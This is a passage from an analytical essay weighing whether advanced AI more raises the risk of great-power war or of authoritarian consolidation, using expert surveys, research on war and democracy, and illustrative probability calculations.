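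The 4-point difference between the rapid and slow progress scenarios by 2050 is only a rough estimate of the probability attributable to AI. The slow scenario also includes AI, and the two scenarios may also differ in ways that AI didn't cause. For example, a forecaster might think rapid progress is most likely if the United States and China are already in a bitter race, and that rivalry would make war more likely regardless of AI's capabilities.

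The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

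*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) appears to compare the two dangers directly. It reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks over the following five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts put the average probability of catastrophic harm at 18% for power centralisation and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical and affordable precautions, they put it at 11% and 12%.

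Neither item matches the outcomes compared here. Power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it covers rich companies as well as dictators. The item on weapons and cyberattacks includes their use by terrorists and criminals. The threshold for a catastrophe was also low for most kinds of harm. Losses of $100 billion counted, as did a million deaths or "authoritarian lock-in", though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. The three-point gap between the two risks is much smaller than the uncertainty about either. The 95% interval is 12% to 25% for power centralisation and 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks.

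The figures are probably too high as well. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea how severe a risk would be might give each level about 20%, which is close to the averages for both risks. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because catastrophes would tend to occur together. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only a 62% chance by 2050 to an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower death threshold.

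### The answers side by side

The table puts together the answers that bear most directly on war or authoritarian rule.

| Respondents | Question | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | If AI caused an existential catastrophe, which scenario occurred? | No limit | War and misuse each between 10% and 12.5% (median) |
| 1,345 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | How much concern do authoritarian rulers using AI to control populations deserve? | 30 years | 73% "substantial" or "extreme" |
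| 3,718 AI researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | What one thing most worries you about AI? | No limit | Power concentration 3.9%, geopolitics 0.2% |
| Foreign-policy experts (Brandt and Segal) | How do the risks of military AI affect great-power conflict? | To 2035 | More likely |
| 111 American security specialists (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Will AI raise the risk of US–China escalation? | Not specified | 54% yes |
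| About 450 strategists (Atlantic Council) | Will there be another world war? | 10 years | 40% yes |
| 272 AI experts (Saeri and colleagues) | How likely is catastrophic harm, without new precautions? | 5 years | Power centralisation 18%, weapons and cyberattacks 21% |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Will at least two more of the ten largest economies be authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid? | To 2040 | About 25% |
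| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Will an AI-related catastrophe kill over 10% of people? | To 2050 | 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress |
| Tom Davidson | Will a small group use AI to seize power in the United States? | 30 years | 10%, against 2% without AI |

None of these answers gives the chance of a great-power war both with and without advanced AI. Stephen Clare's estimate of a 30% chance before 2050 comes closest, but he doesn't separate AI's effect from his other reasons for concern.

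The table's clearest statements about AI's effect concern power, but they don't show that experts expect authoritarian consolidation more than war. The people who gave probabilities for democratic breakdown didn't give any for great-power war in the same exercise, and the strategists who expect a world war weren't estimating AI's contribution to it.

### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in a question can move expert forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The form of the answer also mattered. For the task question, the 50% point was 34 years away when researchers gave probabilities for fixed years,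 but 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities.

Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events gave answers almost a million times lower. AI experts are more used to numbers, so their answers would probably vary less. Still, anyone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance may be choosing a number that feels small, without having judged that 1% is more accurate than 0.1%.

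Forecasters can also answer a different question from the one readers have in mind. In an early question for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, members had to predict how other members would later judge AI's progress, but the first report presented their answers as plain probabilities. The institute corrected the report after a reader objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement.

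Words such as "conflict" and "authoritarian" leave just as much room for error. A strategist who had predicted conflict might count a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in which nobody died, but that wouldn't be a great-power war. A question about whether a country is authoritarian in 2040 doesn't cover whether the regime would survive until 2050, so even the institute's well-defined question measures whether democracy breaks down, not whether the regime that replaces it lasts.

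### Who chooses to answer

Most people who receive these surveys don't respond. The response rate was 15% for Grace and colleagues and 7.6% for O'Donovan and colleagues. People who think the subject is science fiction have little reason to fill in a long form about it. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias from traits such as age or country somewhat less likely, but within each group, those who responded may still have differed from those who didn't in how worried they were.

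Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and say the sample may contain too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, supported the survey. Neither fact makes the 54% wrong, but ten more respondents with the opposite view would have brought it just below half.

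In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected the most advanced AI to stay in a few hands, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The older group was the largest, and a sample of younger experts would have reversed the overall result. The survey also drew 84% of its respondents from North America, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed only Americans. Chinese officials might see the risk of war very differently, and their beliefs would matter as much as American ones in a crisis.

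Profession probably has a similar effect. Strategists study Taiwan and Ukraine, while AI researchers read about surveillance and fake videos, so each group may find the danger it knows best easier to imagine. A fair comparison would require asking both groups about both outcomes, with the same dates and definitions.

### How far ahead experts can see

Experts in a subject are often poor at predicting it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge about their own respondents. Forecasts about AI have also been unstable. Between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. Forecasts of war or dictatorship that depend on when powerful AI arrives would have to change with those estimates.

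Long-range political forecasts are hard to test because the outcomes take years to arrive. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examined predictions experts made in 1988 and 1997, some reaching 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than other experts at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at judging which borders would change. Knowledge therefore helps with only some slow political questions. Nuclear programmes take years and leave traces, whereas borders often change after a sudden collapse that few people expect.

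As events to forecast, great-power war and the fall of a rich democracy look more like border changes than nuclear programmes. Democratic backsliding may be somewhat easier to forecast than war because observers can usually watch it happen over several years, but they would not have that warning before an AI-enabled coup.

Superforecasters' measured record of accuracy comes mostly from questions that closed within about a year. No comparable record exists for events that may happen once in several decades and involve a technology that didn't exist when the earlier forecasts were made. Their agreement with the experts on the ten largest economies is mildly encouraging, but both groups read the same news and could easily make the same mistake.

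Thirty years without a coup in the United States would do little to show whether Davidson's 10% or his 2% figure without AI is the better forecast for the country. Someone who initially trusted both equally should still give the 10% forecast a 48% probability of being right.

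## How each outcome changes the odds of the other

A government can gain powers in wartime that it never gives back, and a dictator can start a war that a more restrained government would have avoided. If AI changes the chance of either great-power war or authoritarian consolidation, it may therefore also change the chance of the other. Most forecasters estimate the two chances separately.

### The garrison state

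In *The Garrison State*, Lasswell (1941) described a future in which soldiers, whom he called specialists on violence, ran modern industrial countries. Bombers had put civilians in as much danger as troops, so he thought rulers would organise the whole nation for war. Anyone who refused to work would have to "obey or die". Rulers would also ban rival parties, abolish legislatures and replace elections with plebiscites that allowed only shows of unanimous support.

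He called this "no dogmatic forecast", and he knew of no country that combined military rule with modern technology. The United States didn't become such a country. It held elections on schedule throughout the Second World War and the Cold War, although it kept a large peacetime army and many more secrets after 1945. Britain postponed its general election until 1945, but voters then removed Winston Churchill just after he had led them to victory in Europe.

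Lasswell thought military rulers would have to keep workers content, because anyone could sabotage an assembly line, so he expected incomes to become somewhat more equal. He expected unskilled workers to fare worst, since machines had reduced their value in both factories and armies. If AI also reduced the value of most other workers, a wartime government would have much less reason to treat them well.

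### What armed conflict does to democracy

*War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) uses V-Dem scores to measure how 135 armed conflicts since 1948 affected democracy in the countries that fought in them. When a conflict began, a country's democracy score fell by about 3% compared with countries at peace in the same region. After ten years it was 13% lower, even though the median conflict lasted only three years. Governments censored the media more and purged more judges. In the year a conflict began, they were 16 percentage points more likely to suspend the constitution.

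Civil wars account for this decline. Ten years after an internal conflict began, a country's score was about 16% lower, but conflicts between countries had no such effect. Among democracies, scores fell substantially only where the state was weak. Winners' scores were nearly 40% lower after ten years, while losers' scores didn't fall. Becoming more autocratic did not help governments win, so Benmelech and Monteiro think leaders took power because war gave them the opportunity, not because fighting required it.

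Countries that went to war had been democratizing faster than their neighbours. New democracies might be more likely both to face a rebellion and to lose their recent gains, which would make war look more damaging to democracy than it is. But this probably explains little of the decline, because the result hardly changed when the researchers removed the countries whose scores had been changing fastest.

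These results suggest that a great-power war would do little lasting damage to a rich democracy with a strong state, but the evidence is thin. Only about 30 of the conflicts were between states, and none was a great-power war, except possibly Korea. The method also excludes countries that fought in another conflict around the same time, so the United States appears only twice.

### Emergency powers

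A government at war can often legally suspend normal limits on its power by declaring a state of emergency. *Autocratization by Decree* studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to become less democratic during an emergency. In an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney put the figure at 59% and suggested that an emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline as well as make it worse. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as an excuse to do so, so part of the 75% increase probably reflects plans that existed before the emergency.

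Even if emergencies cause the whole increase, their effect on a secure democracy is small. If they raise the risk of complete breakdown by the same proportion, a country's annual risk of 0.2% would rise to 0.35%. A five-year emergency would then add less than one percentage point to its chance of becoming an autocracy.

Governments rarely need to break the law to use emergency powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, and finds autocracies more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. AI systems that refused only illegal orders would therefore have helped enforce most of these declarations. A time limit that only the legislature could extend might be a better safeguard, as long as the legislature stayed independent.

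### Conquest, defeat and the vote

Foreign occupation is the most direct way for a great-power war to end a democracy. Germany's conquests in 1940 ended democratic government in Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, and Soviet occupation after 1945 produced communist governments in Eastern Europe that lasted more than 40 years. But American occupation helped make Japan a democracy. Treisman leaves foreign occupations out of his analysis of how long democracies last, so his estimates don't include this danger.

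Nuclear weapons make it unlikely that anyone will occupy the United States or China, but they don't protect every smaller country. If China won a war over Taiwan, about 23 million people could lose their democracy without any change of government in Washington or Beijing. Whether this counts as authoritarian consolidation depends on which countries a forecaster includes.

Political rights have also widened after wars. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, and the United States extended it to women nationwide in 1920. Campaigns for these reforms had begun long before, but wartime service made them harder to refuse. Defeat has brought down dictatorships. Greece's military government collapsed in 1974 after it failed to take over Cyprus, and Argentina's gave way to an elected one in 1983 after losing the Falklands War.

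AI could make the British pattern less common, because a government that fought with drones would have far fewer soldiers and workers to reward. Losing an automated war could still discredit a dictator, but his generals would find it harder to remove him if he alone controlled the weapons.

### Which autocracies start wars

Democracies rarely fight one another, a pattern that political scientists call the democratic peace. A V-Dem policy brief reports that no two states have fought a war while both scored above 0.61 on its electoral democracy index. Two states in a region with little democracy are also 70% more likely to have a deadly conflict than two states in a very democratic region. The brief therefore predicts that the present decline in democracy will lead to more international conflict.

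Critics think something other than democracy explains the peace between democracies. *Assessing the Capitalist Peace* (2013) summarises research by Michael Mousseau, who attributes it to economies in which people routinely make contracts with strangers. He found no deadly conflict in the modern era between two countries with such economies, and no significant effect of democracy once he took the economy into account. Defenders of the democratic peace dispute his results.

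Gartzke (2000) argues in *Preferences and the Democratic Peace* that democracies mostly lack reasons to fight each other. He measured how similar countries' interests were by comparing their votes in the United Nations General Assembly, and found that this similarity accounts for much of the peace between democracies. His opponents reply that democracy itself makes countries vote alike. If they are right, comparing countries with the same voting record hides part of democracy's effect on peace.

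*Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) finds that an unmeasured cause would have to be many times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain away the rarity of war between democracies. Chance or a minor omission is therefore an unlikely explanation. The test is less decisive against Mousseau and Gartzke, who propose causes that researchers can measure and that are much more common among democracies.

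The debate over the democratic peace has limited bearing on great-power war. Of the six possible pairs among the United States, China, Russia and India, only the United States and India could both be democracies. If American democracy failed, the democratic peace would stop applying to at most that one pair. It doesn't protect the United States and China now, so they would have no such protection to lose. American wars with Japan or European countries would become easier to imagine, but they are unlikely for other reasons too.

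The kind of autocracy matters more. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that officials in some dictatorships can punish a leader for a foolish war. She finds that civilian regimes with powerful elites are no more warlike than democracies. Military officers are more inclined to use force, and nobody close to a personalist ruler can reliably restrain or remove him. Personalist systems also tend to select leaders who are more willing to fight.

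AI could turn the safer kind of autocracy, in which a ruler shares power with ministers and generals, into the more dangerous kind, in which he rules alone. If AI systems that obey the ruler replaced those officials, he would lose the people who might stop him from starting a war. This could happen in China without any change in the ruling party, and it would not appear in a count of democratic breakdowns.

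### How an AI race could connect the two

Governments have often used foreign danger to justify secrecy and central control. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the government try to acquire AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. An American programme could lead it to start, and China's response could then seem to justify even tighter control in the United States.

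Foreign governments may see a single national project even where none exists. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, as evidence of American state power. The US government's contracts with leading AI companies will probably strengthen this impression.

If authoritarians consolidated power in the country that leads in AI, rivals would also find that country's promises of restraint even harder to believe. Elections and independent courts make it somewhat harder for a leader to change policy suddenly, and a leader who no longer faces them can break a promise with little personal risk.

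In the earlier example of American restraint, a threatened state attacked if it thought the risk of domination was above about 11%. Suppose the state sees a 25% chance that the United States will gain total dominance. It also thinks the chance that the United States would abuse that position is 40% under a government with normal limits on its power and 60% under a dictator. The risk of domination is then 10% under the limited government, so the state waits, and 15% under the dictator, so it attacks.

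A new autocrat might also get on better with foreign autocrats. If Gartzke is right that shared interests prevent wars, an American autocrat content to let China dominate Asia could be less likely to fight China than a democratic president committed to defending Taiwan.

A dominant state could prevent great-power war by ruling everyone else. Rendall and colleagues say that a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace international anarchy, in which no government stands above the others, with a hierarchy. Great-power war would then be impossible because only one great power would remain. A fight over who controlled it would be a civil war, even if it killed many people. The risk of great-power war might therefore rise while one state was pulling ahead and fall almost to zero once it had won.

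### A joint calculation

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the chance of great-power war is 20%. If war happens, the chance of authoritarian consolidation is 30%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 8%. The total chance of consolidation is

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.08 = 0.124

or about 12%. War also occurs in 6 of those 12.4 percentage points, or 48% of the cases of consolidation. But war doesn't cause all of them. Without the war, 8% of the same futures would still have led to consolidation, so war itself adds 4.4 points, about 35% of the total.

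War can instead make consolidation less likely, for example by discrediting a would-be dictator who loses. If the chance of consolidation after a war is only 3%, the total is

0.20 × 0.03 + 0.80 × 0.08 = 0.07

and war accompanies only 9% of the cases of consolidation.

| What happens | War makes consolidation more likely | War makes consolidation less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.0% | 0.6% |
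| War only | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Consolidation only | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Neither | 73.6% | 73.6% |

If AI raised the chance of war from 20% to 25%, the chance of consolidation would rise by 1.1 points in the first case and fall by about 0.3 in the second. So even if the two outcomes are strongly linked, AI's effect on the chance of war would change the chance of consolidation by a much smaller amount.

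The increase from 8% to 30% is probably too large for rich democracies, because wars between states seem to have done little damage to democracy since 1948. An increase to 13% is easier to defend. The total chance of consolidation would then be 9%, and 29% of those cases would also involve war.

War and consolidation may also tend to occur together even if neither causes the other, because rapid AI progress could make both more likely. Suppose rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening and would bring a 34% chance of war and a 20% chance of consolidation, while slower progress would bring chances of 14% and 5%. Even if war and consolidation are independent at each speed, consolidation happens in 13% of the futures with a war and 9% of those without one. In this example, slowing AI progress would make both less likely, but preventing a war would not change the chance of consolidation.

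### War and consolidation on one scale

A fair comparison needs the same period and the same countries for both outcomes, and should count only what AI adds. The world's ten largest economies are a convenient set, because they include all four states usually counted as great powers and eight countries that were not authoritarian in 2026. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- The period is the next 30 years.
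- War means a great-power war between any two of these four states. Without advanced AI, its chance is 21%, in line with the historical record.
- Consolidation means that at least one of the eight countries becomes an autocracy and the new regime lasts ten years. Without advanced AI, each country has a 0.2% annual risk of breakdown, and half of new autocracies last that long.
- The eight countries' risks are independent.
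- AI raises the annual risks of war and of breakdown by a quarter each. These increases are invented.

Without advanced AI, the chance of consolidation is also 21%, by coincidence. AI raises the chance of war to 25.5% and of consolidation to 25.9%, so the probabilities attributable to AI are almost equal. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | AI adds to war (points) | AI adds to consolidation (points) |
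|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| AI doubles the annual risk of war | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| AI lowers the annual risk of war by 10% | −1.9 | 4.6 |
| AI doubles the annual risk of breakdown | 4.5 | 16.8 |
| AI also helps 70% of new autocracies last ten years | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| A new autocracy must last 30 years to count | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Only the United States counts | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The last row counts only wars that involve the United States, and assumes that these make up two-thirds of the risk. War is then more likely than consolidation, because the row counts consolidation in only one country. AI would have to more than double the American risk of lasting autocracy to make the two equally likely. Davidson's estimate that AI makes a coup about five times as likely each year would be more than enough to make consolidation the more likely outcome.

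Shared shocks have a similar effect. If the same crisis would bring down either all eight democracies or none of them, the chance that at least one falls is the same as the chance that any one of them does. AI would then add only 0.7 percentage points to the chance of consolidation. The actual overlap in risk is probably somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

The comparison also leaves out existing autocracies, and including them could reverse the ranking again. Suppose China's ruling party has a 4% annual risk of losing power, which is typical of single-party regimes, and AI lowers it to 3%. Its chance of lasting another 30 years would rise from 29% to 40%. This 11-point increase is larger than AI's effect on war in most rows of the table, but the evidence that AI can lower the party's risk by that much is weak.

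### Policies that trade one risk for the other

Combining a country's leading AI companies into one government project could reduce the risk of war. The companies would no longer race against one another, one site could be easier to guard than several, and the government could slow the work if it reached an agreement with a rival country. But a few officials would control the country's most powerful AI, and the secrecy needed to stop foreign spies would also keep out journalists and most legislators.

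Suppose such a project lowers the chance of war from 20% to 15% but raises the chance of consolidation if there is no war from 8% to 12%. In the joint calculation, the total chance of consolidation rises from 12.4% to 14.7%, and the chance of avoiding both rises slightly, from 73.6% to 74.8%. Whether the project is worthwhile then depends on how much worse a lasting dictatorship would be than a war.

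Centralisation might also fail to reduce the risk of war. If the United States put its best researchers and computers under military control, a rival could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to dominate the world. Centralisation seems most useful for preventing war if it comes with an international agreement and inspections, and most dangerous if a government adopts it to win a race.

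Spreading powerful AI among many companies and countries makes exclusive control by one ruler less likely, but it gives inspectors more projects to watch and more actors a chance to cause a crisis. Automating the armed forces quickly could deter a foreign attack, but it could also remove soldiers who might refuse to take part in a coup.

Some measures could lower both risks. Patell and Guest consider restraining the United States by changing its war powers, its rules for using AI inside government and how it chooses the people who work with AI. If Congress had to approve certain uses of the most powerful systems, a president would find it harder to use them against another country or against opponents at home. Such limits might leave the United States with less of a military advantage, but it accepted that during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations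 with the Soviet Union stable instead of to give itself the best chance of winning a nuclear war.
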